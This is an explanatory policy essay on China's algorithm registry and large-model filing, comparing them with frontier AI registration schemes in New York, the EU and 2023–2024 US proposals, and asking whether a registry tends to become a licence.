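# China's algorithm registry as a precedent for registering frontier AI models

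## How China's registry works, and the terms of the debate

China's algorithm registry is a government database of the algorithms behind public online services. Since March 2022, companies whose services can influence public opinion have had to describe their algorithms in it and obtain a filing number. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, runs the registry and since 2023 has also required filings for chatbots, image generators and other generative AI. Governments elsewhere now want to keep records of the most capable AI models, their developers, or the computing power behind them. New York, for example, opened a registration portal for large developers in November 2026. China has already required filings for several years and received thousands of them.

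### The regulator and its rules

The CAC is both a Communist Party body and a state body. Its website carries both names, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China, and its short name in Chinese is 国家网信办. It mainly regulates what people read and post online. In July 2026 it circulated a draft revision of China's general rules on internet services, 国家网信办's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见的通知* (2026). Under Article 4 of that draft, the agency coordinates cybersecurity work nationwide and enforces the rules on online content, while the telecommunications regulator handles market access and the police deal with cybercrime.

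Filing (*beian*) is an old tool of Chinese administration, and the CAC first applied it to algorithms because it was worried about news. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) attributes the first rules to the rise of Toutiao, an app whose algorithm chose stories for each reader, which threatened the Party's ability to set a single narrative. The CAC published a draft on recommendation algorithms in August 2021. Four agencies signed the final version on December 31, and it took effect on March 1, 2022. It does not use the term "artificial intelligence." It gave users the right to switch off recommendations and gave some protection to delivery workers whose schedules are set by an algorithm.

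Article 24 of these rules requires a provider to file, within ten working days of starting a service, its name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it intends to make public. Article 27 also requires a security assessment. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article that draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, Bit Wise takes the deadline as a sign that the drafters intended a simple registration after launch. Whether regulators have since turned registration into a licence for generative AI is disputed.

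The rules on "deep synthesis", in force since January 10, 2023, extended the filing duty to software that generates or alters text, images, audio and video. They also cover companies that supply the technology to other businesses, which is classed as technical support. One model can therefore need two filings. The search company Baidu has one for the app and website where consumers use its ERNIE model and another for its products for business clients.

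Six months later, the CAC and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 17 again requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 rules. In practice, the CAC built a second, stricter procedure alongside the old one, as described below, though the written requirements had changed little. A national standard followed in 2025, with security requirements ranging from audits of training data to monitoring after launch, and rules on AI services that imitate human companions came into force in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm 植德律师事务所.

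### Who has to file

The duty applies to services with "public opinion properties" or a "capacity for social mobilization". All three sets of rules use this test, and none defines it. According to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026), the test in practice covers every AI service open to the public in China, including chatbots, image generators and interfaces through which outside users can call a model, wherever the developer is based. In July 2026, for example, the CAC announced that Apple Intelligence and six other generative AI services that run on phones had completed their filing, in a notice carried by the state news agency Xinhua (新华网, *7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, 2026). The limits of the test are less certain, but industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials read it broadly and may include some products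 meant only for business customers.

The test does not depend on a model's size, training compute or capabilities. A model that a laboratory keeps to itself does not influence the public, so it arguably needs no filing. The same applies to internal deployment, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. It is hard to know how many models are unregistered for this reason. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that the country had 305 models, of which only around 45 percent had successfully registered. Some of the others were presumably still waiting to be registered, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have intended to put them online.

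### Two procedures

A company with a generative AI product typically starts with the algorithm filing, which is done entirely online and is largely a formality. The provider chooses among seven categories: personalized recommendation, information retrieval, content filtering, ranking, scheduling, and two for generative AI, one for companies that serve end users and one for those that supply other businesses. Each category has its own template for the security self-assessment, in which the provider assesses its own system's risks. Providers that recommend or rank content must address bias, manipulation and user autonomy, while those offering generative AI must concentrate on national security, misinformation and harmful outputs.

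Many algorithms need no further filing, but public-facing generative AI also goes through the large-model filing. That name comes from practitioners, not the CAC, and Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of the procedure. The provider submits further documents and opens test accounts for the provincial cyberspace office. Officials then test the model before launch, though some lawyers say agencies under contract to the CAC do this. If the results are unsatisfactory, the provider adjusts the model and testing starts again. Much else was unclear in 2024, when the lawyers Bit Wise consulted disagreed on whether the company or the CAC starts the procedure, and on whether provincial offices test models themselves or only forward the documents to Beijing.

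Applications that only call a model that has already passed the large-model filing, such as a travel app that answers questions through another company's chatbot, go through a simpler process. Their operators register with the local cyberspace office instead.

The documents for the two main procedures overlap to a large extent:

| | Algorithm filing | Large-model filing |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Business licence; identity papers of the legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm; signed compliance letter; website licence | The same |
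| Algorithm | Name, category and purpose; data sources, architecture and logic; risk controls; security self-assessment | The same, with a longer self-assessment covering data and model security |
| Product | Functions and how users reach them; monthly active users; personalization controls; protection of minors | The same |
| Further documents | None | Model service agreement; data annotation rules; list of blocked keywords; set of test questions |
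| Review | Procedural check online | Repeated consultation and testing |

The public sees very little of this file. For an algorithm filing, the CAC publishes the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the main purpose, the filing number and a short non-technical description. Most of the first thirty entries, published in August 2022, filled a single page. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, worked out from the registry's user manual that the regulator receives much more, including the names and sources of training datasets. The CAC does not publish the security self-assessment, or the keyword lists and test questions from the large-model filing. It announces only completed large-model filings, so outsiders cannot count the companies that gave up or are still trying.

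The published part of the registry has become easier to search, though its entries contain no more information than before. For years the CAC released them in batches of Word documents, which researchers had to download and compile by hand. On November 9, 2026, it replaced the old filing website with a single system for generative AI, algorithms, deep synthesis and blockchain services, which the public can search online (国家网信办, *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告*, 2026).

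Providers must also report changes to their filed information within ten working days and cancel the filing within twenty working days of closing a recommendation service. A company that skips the procedure risks a blocked launch, a forced takedown or a fine, and in extreme cases the individuals responsible face criminal liability. Some app stores now refuse new listings without a filing number.

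### The size of the registry

In November 2025 the registry held 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities, according to Pi and colleagues. About three quarters of these entities had filed a single algorithm. Tencent had the most entries with 33, followed by ByteDance with 23 and Baidu with 19. The registry began with recommendation algorithms, but by then most entries were for generative AI. Generative AI services for end users made up 67.3 percent of the entries, and generative AI technical support for other businesses made up a further 20 percent.

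The CAC keeps a separate count for the stricter procedure. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed it, and local offices had registered 955 applications under the lighter one, according to 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 and 435 at the end of 2025. Completed filings grew by two thirds in ten months, and registered applications more than doubled.

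One service can appear in both the algorithm count and the large-model count, so adding the two could count it twice. The 67.3 percent share comes to roughly 3,900 algorithm entries for generative AI services in November 2025, compared with 748 completed large-model filings a month later. The units do not match exactly, since a company may file one model under several products, but most generative AI entries in the registry seem to belong to services that had not themselves completed the large-model filing.

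### Terms from the Western debate

Western lawmakers use different terms from China's, based on computation and danger rather than public opinion. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because capability is difficult to define in a statute, most Western laws define frontier models by how much computation developers used to train them.

A training run is the computation that produces a model from data. It takes place before anyone can use the model, which is why some proposals would have developers register at this stage. The unit of measurement is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and total FLOP measures how much computation a run used. A common rule of thumb for language models is

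total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies, typically 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The developer in this example would have duties under the lower threshold and none under the higher one.

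The threshold is a proxy for legislators' main concern, dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as expert help with biological weapons or autonomous cyberattack. More computation tends to produce more capable models, but the total FLOP used in a training run does not show whether a particular model has a particular ability. Finding out requires a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do when its abilities are fully drawn out, for example by giving it good tools and removing its tendency to refuse certain requests.

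### Three levels of regulatory visibility

A registry is supposed to provide regulatory visibility, meaning what a regulator knows about AI systems. This visibility has three levels. At the level of identity, the regulator knows who is developing what. At the level of description, it knows how the developer describes the system, including its data, purpose and risks. At the level of capability, it knows what the system can do, including anything the developer has not mentioned or noticed.

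The Chinese registry identifies companies, at least those whose services reach the public. DeepSeek first appeared in the batch published in June 2024, seven months before its language model drew worldwide attention. But the published fields include no measure of a model's strength, so they would not have distinguished DeepSeek from the other companies on the list.

The registry mostly collects descriptions, nearly all written by the companies. Pi and colleagues doubt that the authorities can fully verify such detailed submissions. Even an unverified file may be useful to an agency that starts with no information. Sheehan and Du argue that before the registry, Chinese officials did not know what they were missing, and that with a skeletal record they can at least see what to ask for next. The document list later grew, which fits this account.

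Officials could learn about a model's capabilities only through the large-model filing, because it is the only process in which they put questions to the model itself. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected those tests to focus on content security, meaning whether a chatbot produces forbidden text.

That expectation fits the scheme's purpose. China's registry is the earliest large registration scheme for private-sector AI, and the CAC created it to manage online information. The agency's current enforcement has the same focus. In July 2026 it announced the first results of a campaign against abuses in AI applications. 植德律师事务所 lists these as action against more than 14,000 products and the removal of over six million items of illegal information. A government that registers frontier models wants to learn about a dangerous capability before it does harm, so the question is how much it can learn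 from a filing requirement that China designed to monitor public opinion.

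## Registration, notification and licensing

Lawmakers use the words registration, notification and licensing loosely, and the Chinese word *beian* covers duties of very different weight. These requirements differ in whether the developer must wait for an answer before going ahead and whether the state can refuse.

Registration requires a developer to give the state certain information, but the developer can launch without waiting for a response, and the state cannot refuse the launch. Officials can ask for a missing field or fine a company that never files. Notification makes the developer wait, either for a fixed period or until the authority confirms receipt, but the authority still cannot refuse. If officials object to what they read during that time, they have to use another law to stop the launch. Licensing makes the developer wait and lets the state refuse.

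| | Must the developer wait? | Can the state refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | No | No |
| Notification | Yes | No |
| Licensing | Yes | Yes |

A notice that a company sends after launch counts as registration on this test, whatever its title, because nobody waits for anything.

A company could file the same form under registration, notification or licensing, so the paperwork does not settle which one it faces. The form might ask for the company's name, a description of its model and a report on the risks. The developer's position depends on whether an official enters the form in a database, holds it for thirty days while colleagues read it, or keeps it until the company has changed the model.

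Chinese administration has long kept filing and licensing apart, at least on paper. Sheehan's history of the AI rules (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) lists filing systems for construction projects, books and even the colour of each car, all meant simply to give the government a record. Non-commercial websites file, while commercial ones need a licence. But some filings already made people wait. In August 2023 the industry ministry ordered mobile apps to file, and according to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, new apps could not launch until their filing was complete. Apps for news or religion also needed a separate permit. Another firm, Winston & Strawn, advised treating the new filing as a "pseudo-approval process" in *Mobile Apps Seeking to Operate in China Must Conduct Filings* (2023).

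### What a provider waits for in China

As written, the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms require registration rather than a licence, because the filing deadline falls after launch. The Interim Measures of 2023 refer to the same procedure, and the articles that require a security assessment do not mention official approval of the result. Someone reading only these texts might conclude that a provider could launch a chatbot first and file afterwards.

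Companies that offer chatbots to the public go through a separate process, the large-model filing, which a guide from the Guangzhou city government sets out in six steps. The company reports to the provincial cyberspace office and collects a form, prepares its documents, and then assesses its own model and sets up test accounts. It submits the documents and accounts, and the provincial office reads the file and tests the model. If the office is not satisfied, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model according to the feedback and applies again. Otherwise, the office passes the case to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews the documents and the technology a second time. The company receives a filing number if it passes this review and has to start the filing again if it fails.

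The company must supply test accounts with and without its moderation layer, so officials can see how the model behaves on its own as well as the product that customers would use. The guide's word for the provincial decision is *shenpi*, the ordinary Chinese term for examination and approval. The guide also makes clear, at least for Guangdong province, that the company starts the procedure and the provincial office runs its own tests, two points on which lawyers disagreed in 2024.

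Companies must wait for the authorities to accept their filings. The authorities can refuse, but they rarely need to do so outright. One lawyer told Bit Wise that it is not really possible to fail, only to try again, though some companies may go on trying for a long time. For a company with a finished product, never being accepted has much the same effect as being refused, and may be worse because there is no final decision to contest.

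Article 2 of the Interim Measures, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家网信办), exempts generative AI that is not offered to the public in China, but developers cannot avoid the wait just by calling a launch a test. The law firm Han Kun (2023) warned that a trial with enough users may count as a public service, as may a tool sold to a business that offers it to its own customers.

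### The Zhang and Sheehan readings

In early 2024, two scholars of Chinese AI policy reached opposite conclusions about this system. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, reported lawyers' observations that many AI companies no longer needed a licence before launch and only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices. Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun to treat registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety and security.

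Bit Wise compared the two passages and put the question to several Chinese lawyers who had taken companies through the filing. Their answers, from April to June 2024, mostly support Sheehan, because officials can keep a product offline until they are satisfied with it. Officials also seem to stay in touch with the provider afterwards, much as they do with social media platforms. This evidence is limited because the lawyers contradicted one another on details, the procedure they described varied between companies and changed within a few months, and Sheehan commented on a draft of the article.

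Zhang and Sheehan may have been describing different companies. The lawyers Zhang cites described a relaxation since late 2023, and by the end of 2024 the CAC was separately counting applications that only had to register with local offices. Companies with such applications would have reported something close to what Zhang describes, though not identical, because under the Guangzhou guide they do not have to submit a security assessment at all.

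The disagreement is also partly about how strict the system is, which the two questions do not measure. According to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024), the authorities approved the first chatbots, including those of Baidu, SenseTime and Zhipu AI, in August 2023. The Interim Measures took effect that same month, so well-placed companies evidently did not wait long. This fits Zhang's wider view that Chinese regulators put growth ahead of control, but the companies still needed the authorities' approval, even if it came quickly.

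The large-model filing operates as a licence, though its purpose may well have been more modest. The Hong Kong lawyers McLellan, Leung and Qu (2024) describe the intent as letting regulators see which AI services companies are deploying, with oversight as necessary. A registry could do that. Pi and colleagues describe the whole Chinese system as pre-market approval, but this seems too strong for the algorithm filing, which is still largely a procedural check.

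### What the 190 approved models show

In August 2024 a CAC official said that more than 190 generative AI models had completed the procedure. Yicai Global (2024) wrote that the models "have been registered", while TechNode, using a slightly lower official count from the same month, wrote that they had "received approval".

The figure shows that the procedure was working and that many services completed it in its first year. It cannot show how often the CAC turns companies away, because the agency publishes only completed filings. The pass rate would be 95 percent if 200 models had applied by that date, but less than half if 400 had, and the public record rules out neither. The 36kr estimate of how many Chinese models had registered does not give a pass rate either, since some developers may never have applied.

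Even a complete list of applicants would not show the full effect. According to Bit Wise, some companies may turn to business customers, or launch abroad first while they wait for a result at home. Others presumably change their models before they apply, hoping to pass on the first attempt. A low refusal rate could therefore mean that officials ask for little, or that companies have learned what to expect.

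### The backlog and the lighter track

Completed filings are better evidence of how much work the CAC can handle. In 2024 one of Bit Wise's lawyers said that the agency was struggling to keep up and was considering dividing models by risk and requiring the full procedure only for a smaller, high-risk group. That spring the agency had similarly relaxed its security assessments for companies that send data abroad, partly because it could not process all the applications. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the large-model filing, reduce its cost to companies and improve the "classification and grading" of AI systems.

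The main relief since then has come from the lighter procedure for applications that call a model already on file. Its Chinese name is *dengji*, which also translates as "registration". The CAC's periodic notices count these applications separately from large-model filings:

| Total by the end of | Large-model filings | Applications through *dengji* |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
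| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

In 2025, the full filing procedure still had more new entries than the lighter registration procedure (*dengji*), 446 to 330. In the first ten months of 2026, registration overtook filing, 520 to 497. In September and October alone, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported 224 new applications through *dengji* and 133 new filings. The 2024 figures come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, the 2025 figures from MLex, and the February 2026 figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services*.

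The CAC also completes full filings faster than before. It completed 48 in January and February 2026, compared with 133 in September and October. The agency does not say how many companies are waiting, so it is unclear whether the backlog has cleared.

*Dengji* (registration) divides services by the model they use rather than by risk. As the CAC describes it, a travel planner and a medical adviser that call the same filed model would both qualify, although a mistake by the medical adviser could do far more harm. The reason seems to be that officials have already tested the model.

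It is also unclear how light the procedure is. Pi and colleagues describe it as mainly record-keeping, with no substantive approval beforehand. The Guangzhou guide drops the security assessment report but still lists test accounts, blocked keywords and test questions among the materials, and officials issue the number only after a successful review. Applicants there may well still have to wait for a decision, even if it comes sooner.

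In July 2026, the rules on AI companions introduced a division more closely tied to risk. China Daily reports that the regulator promised "prudent and tiered regulation" of these services. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a provider must send a safety assessment to the provincial cyberspace office before launch, and again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The provincial offices review the reports in writing once a year. The rules explicitly require reporting before launch, which the 2022 rules did not do for algorithm filings. However, they cover only products that offer continuing emotional interaction, so they don't apply to a very capable model without that feature.

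### App stores and city subsidies

Fines alone would give a large company little reason to file. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines under the companion rules reach at most 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000), and only when a violation has endangered life or health and caused harm. Being unable to distribute a product costs far more, so the rules also require app stores to check whether a companion app has completed its assessment and filing. A store that finds a violation must act, for example by refusing to list the app or removing it.

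Most Chinese app stores, including those of Tencent and Huawei, have asked since at least 2017 for the general filing that every Chinese website needs, and Apple began to ask for it in autumn 2023, according to MacRumors' *Apple Adopts Tighter Chinese App Store Rules, Closing Foreign App Loophole* (2023). The filing has nothing to do with algorithms, but to obtain it a developer must have a company in China or work with a local publisher, and many foreign developers had neither. The filing, which records who runs a service, thus became a barrier to entering the market. Earlier in 2023, Apple had also removed more than 100 generative AI apps from its Chinese store while the government was preparing its new rules, as PYMNTS's *Chinese Tech Giants Begin Enforcing New Government App Rules* reports.

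Pi and colleagues found that the app stores that now require an algorithm filing number acted on directives from regulators. The 2022 rules let a provider launch before filing, but a provider that depends on one of these stores needs the number first. This change did not require the CAC to amend the rules. A service that runs only on a website can avoid the store's check, but the CAC also tells generative AI services to display the name and number of the model they use, so that anyone can see whether it is on file.

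Cities offer rewards as well. Shenzhen pays subsidies of up to one million yuan per registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues, and Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) advertises more than 200 filed models, 30 percent of the national total. Such rewards may bring in companies that were unsure whether they had to file. They also make the size of the registry a poor measure of AI activity, since some of the growth may come from companies that file for the money. Cities that compete for AI companies also have little interest in a slow procedure, and this could put some pressure on the provincial offices that do the testing.

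### Whether a registry becomes a licence

Critics of registration often fear that it is the first step towards licensing. Put as an argument, with China as the example, the worry has four premises:

1. A duty to file needs a consequence for companies that ignore it, and the obvious one is that a product without a filing may not operate.
2. Once a product needs a filing number to operate, officials can stop a launch by withholding the number.
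3. Officials who have a product on file will share the blame if it does harm, so they have a reason to withhold the number until they are satisfied.
4. App stores, customers and subsidy programmes come to treat the number as a mark of approval, which makes it more costly to be without one.

If all four hold, a registry tends to become a licence even though no legislature has voted for one.

The weakest claim is that a company must lose the right to operate if it does not file. A government can fine the company instead, or do nothing. Britain has required its central government departments since February 2024 to publish records of the algorithmic tools they use, and Pi and colleagues found that a department that fails to do so faces no formal consequence and can still use the tool. That register has not become a licence, but the comparison does not prove much, because the register covers the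 government's own tools and gives officials no private company to delay.

China's algorithm filing is a better counterexample. The same regulator runs it, a company that skips it can lose access to the market, and after more than three years and thousands of entries it was still close to a formality. The CAC became demanding when chatbots arrived. This suggests that officials' fear of blame matters most, since they withheld acceptance from the products that worried them and left the rest alone. A registry for frontier models could therefore become demanding in other countries too, because officials there are most likely to worry about those systems.

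Defenders of registration can reply that the Chinese shift came from official discretion and unwritten procedure, both of which a statute can limit. The history gives them some support, since the written duty had hardly changed when the stricter procedure appeared. One of Bit Wise's lawyers said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." In summer 2023 regulators relied on a 2018 assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. They then replaced it with the present large-model filing, which the CAC runs alone.

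To prevent this, a legislature can make a filing take effect on receipt and let officials reject it only if information is missing. It can also set a deadline after which silence counts as acceptance, and let companies challenge a rejection in court. Officials would still have a reason to delay a product that worried them, but delay would no longer keep it off the market.

Such a statute would bind only the regulator. App stores, cloud providers and insurers could still refuse to deal with a company that has no entry in the register. Lacking an entry matters more where the law forbids developers to operate without filing, as New York's does for large frontier developers, or where customers may use only registered models, as one proposal would require. In those cases a lost form or a processing delay could seriously harm a developer, and automatic acceptance is the main protection against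 that.

The drawback of this protection is that officials under such a statute would have to accept a complete filing even if it described something alarming, and could stop the launch only under a separate power with its own grounds and procedure. The CAC acquired the ability to hold back a model without any such legislation. Bit Wise notes that this kind of licensing system gives the government a stronger tool for social control now, and perhaps for dealing with the risks of frontier AI later.

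## Registering companies and models in Western law and proposals

A register can list companies or models. A register of companies has one entry per developer, which changes when the developer moves or changes owners. A register of models gains an entry with each new system, so it can also include facts about each system, such as its size or safety test results. China's algorithm filing combines the two, because each entry lists an algorithm and the company behind it. In the West, two proposals from 2023 and 2024 would have governments register models, and the European Union requires a notice about each very large model. New York has chosen to register companies, while California registers neither.

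### The 2023 proposal for a confidential registry

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable language model, in March 2023. Four months later Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that governments could not judge such models because they knew only what the companies chose to disclose. Even the companies could only guess what their competitors were building. The three, one of whom had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018, considered this undemocratic as well as risky because it left decisions with wide social effects to executives who answer to shareholders.

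Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry that would cover models slightly more capable than GPT-4. A developer would describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a secure government office, for instance in the US Department of Commerce or Department of Energy, but would keep the model and the data. Corporations, securities brokers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens already have to register in similar ways. Hadfield and colleagues thought existing laws on export controls and sensitive information might support a first version without new legislation.

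Hadfield and colleagues proposed a registry whose filings only the government would see. A draft of the EU's AI Act at that time would have required developers to enter details of their models in a public database. The group objected that some commercial details should be protected to encourage innovation, though it accepted that publishing some information might be worthwhile later. Confidentiality would prevent competitors and academic researchers, who are well placed to spot implausible entries, from checking the filings.

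Hadfield and colleagues would also make it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. This would bind customers as well as developers, so a bank buying access to a model could ask for proof of registration. They expected that most of those who registered would be harmless, and hoped that the registry would help expose those who did not register. That hope seems optimistic, because a developer that never files does not appear in the register, and officials have to learn of it some other way. Customers could report it, but there would be none if the developer kept the model for its own use.

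The proposal did not require licences, although it treated registration as groundwork for them in areas such as the power grid. However, its penalty for an inadequate or deceptive filing would bring registration close to licensing. At minimum, the model would be removed from the registry, and since nobody could lawfully use an unregistered model, removal would take it off the market. An official who interpreted "inadequate" broadly would have much of the power that the CAC has over chatbots. The essay does not mention China's registry, which had then been running for sixteen months.

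### The 2024 field list

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, turned the idea into a detailed plan. Hadfield was one of them, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the report. A model would qualify if it used 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 10^14 tokens of data or 10^12 active parameters. A much lower compute threshold would apply to models trained mainly on material from fields such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or known to make such work easier. The developer would then file:

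- its legal name, trade names, registration or tax number, legal form, address and contacts, including one for emergencies
- the name, market status and release date of each version of the model
- the model's licence, and whether outsiders can obtain its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its training data or its source code
- the total number of parameters, accurate to within 10 percent, and the average number active in use
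- the compute used in training and any later fine-tuning, to within 10 percent
- the number of tokens in the training data, to within 5 percent, and the types of data, chosen from a list
- a description of the architecture, detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but too general to copy
- the computing capacity of the hardware, and the name of any cloud provider
- the measures that protect the weights, data and source code
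- the methods and results of the developer's own evaluations, including successful attempts to break its safeguards
- the model's main purpose and any major alternative uses, in plain language
- how the developer monitors the model after release, and what it does when something goes wrong

The list leaves out the locations of data centres, information that could help saboteurs. It also leaves out the sources and copyright status of training data, although the report's summary includes provenance. Companies treat their data as a commercial advantage and fear lawsuits over it, so requiring them to disclose sources could have delayed the whole registry.

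Evaluation results are the main evidence about dangerous capabilities in such a filing, but they would cover only the tests the developer chose to run. McKernon and colleagues judged in 2024 that the science of evaluation was too immature to prescribe particular tests. A developer that tested its model for cyberattack capabilities but not biological ones would have no biology results to file.

McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before giving the public access. They considered an earlier deadline, like the one for new drugs in the United States, which companies must register before clinical trials begin, but decided that a filing made during training would be less reliable and that developers would waste effort registering models they never released. They concede that a model can do harm before release, for example if someone steals it or developers lose control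 of it during testing, and they want governments to gain insight into development in the long term. Until then, purely internal deployment would stay outside their registry, as it arguably does in China.

After registration, the developer would confirm or correct its entries twice a year. McKernon and colleagues thought quarterly reports, which the US Department of Commerce had just proposed, were too burdensome, but they expected yearly updates to go out of date in such a fast-moving field. Similar versions of a model could share an entry. The developer would file a full new submission only when a version exceeded the strongest earlier one by a set margin, such as 20 percent more compute.

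McKernon and colleagues rejected licences and mandatory standards because nobody yet knew which safety measures were worth imposing. They would enforce registration mainly by requiring businesses to check that any qualifying model they used was registered, much as banks must verify who their customers are. Businesses that failed to check would be fined, and developers that failed to file would pay a percentage of their annual turnover or a fixed daily sum. They preferred a percentage because developers range from small academic teams to the largest technology companies, and they cited the EU's data protection law, under which fines can reach 4 percent of global turnover.

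Only approved officials could read the entries, but the public could check whether a particular model was registered. To make checking easier, McKernon and colleagues suggest a certificate and a logo, and in one place call it a "stamp of approval", although the scheme has no approval step. A logo that businesses have to look for could well become as important as the filing number is to Chinese app stores.

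They describe China's registry briefly, mentioning a duty to report basic data and giving the registry's main purpose as managing the effect of generative AI on public opinion. They conclude that the registry and early schemes in the United States and the EU together gave governments too little insight into the capabilities, architecture, compute and security of frontier models.

This seems fair for compute, but China's algorithm filing already covered architecture and data sources, and by 2024 Chinese officials were also testing chatbots before launch. McKernon and colleagues discuss neither point, so their case against combining a registry with licensing leaves out the most relevant example, a registration duty that became a licence in practice.

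### New York's disclosure statement

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, aligned much of the law with California's. They also require large developers to register, which California does not.

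Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, published by the New York State Senate as *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), sets out this duty. From January 1, 2027, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, even in part, without a current disclosure statement. A developer is large if it has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. An independent start-up with billions in investment but little revenue would not have to register, however capable its model.

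In its statement, the developer lists every name it does business under, the addresses of its headquarters and all its New York offices, and its main owners. It also names three contacts for questions from the office or other government bodies. A privately held developer lists everyone who owns 5 percent or more of it, or did in the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it lists only owners with 50 percent or more. A subsidiary would therefore name its parent, but a listed developer with no shareholder that large would list no owners.

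Nothing on this list identifies a model. The developer renews the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model changes or the filed information changes materially. Releasing a new model changes none of the listed information, so a company could file in December 2026 and release several models over the next two years without having to update its entry. However, the office may require information beyond the list in the statute.

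Such a record is still useful. McKernon and colleagues point out that corporate registers identify someone who can receive legal papers, which makes it possible to take a company to court. Officials who learn of a serious incident also need to know whom to call. The focus on owners may reflect the habits of the agency in charge, the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers.

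EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened the registration portal on November 10, 2026. Large developers must register by January 1, 2027, and share the cost of running the scheme.

DIGIT must publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The statute does not make clear whether the list will include the developers' owners. The law exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from public-records requests but does not mention disclosure statements, so journalists may be able to obtain the ownership lists unless another exemption applies.

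A developer that fails to file, or to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day after notice and a hearing. Over a year this comes to $365,000, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for the smallest company that has to register. A fine of 4 percent, the European ceiling that McKernon and colleagues cite, would cost the same company $20 million. If a large developer fails to transmit a document that the act requires, the attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The disclosure statement is arguably such a document, though no court has ruled on this yet.

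New York puts no duty on customers, so a hospital in Buffalo may use a model whose developer never registered. Developers therefore do not face the market pressure that McKernon and colleagues mainly relied on.

### The EU's notice for each model

The EU's AI Act requires providers to notify regulators about individual models. Article 52 applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", which the act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model meets the condition, presumably a compute figure in most cases.

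The provider may also argue that its model does not present systemic risk, the act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model on its own initiative once it learns of the model. The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

The Digital Omnibus, a recent revision of the act, kept this duty. The European Commission's *Article 52* page, which follows the text in force on July 27, 2026, still gives the two-week deadline. Although the act uses the word "notify", the provider can proceed without waiting for a reply, so the duty counts as registration under the test applied above to Chinese filings.

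The Commission learns little from such a notice about what the model can do, but other articles require more. As McKernon and colleagues describe, providers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation that covers architecture and the number of parameters. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The EU has a separate register for high-risk systems, which are defined by uses such as education or policing, but the register mainly serves as a directory of contacts.

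### The fields side by side

The table covers what each scheme collects at registration and leaves out documents that the same laws require elsewhere.

| | New York disclosure statement | EU Article 52 notice | 2024 proposal | China's two filings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Company | Model | Model | Algorithm or AI service |
| Recipient | DIGIT | European Commission | National government agency | CAC; provincial office first for the large-model filing |
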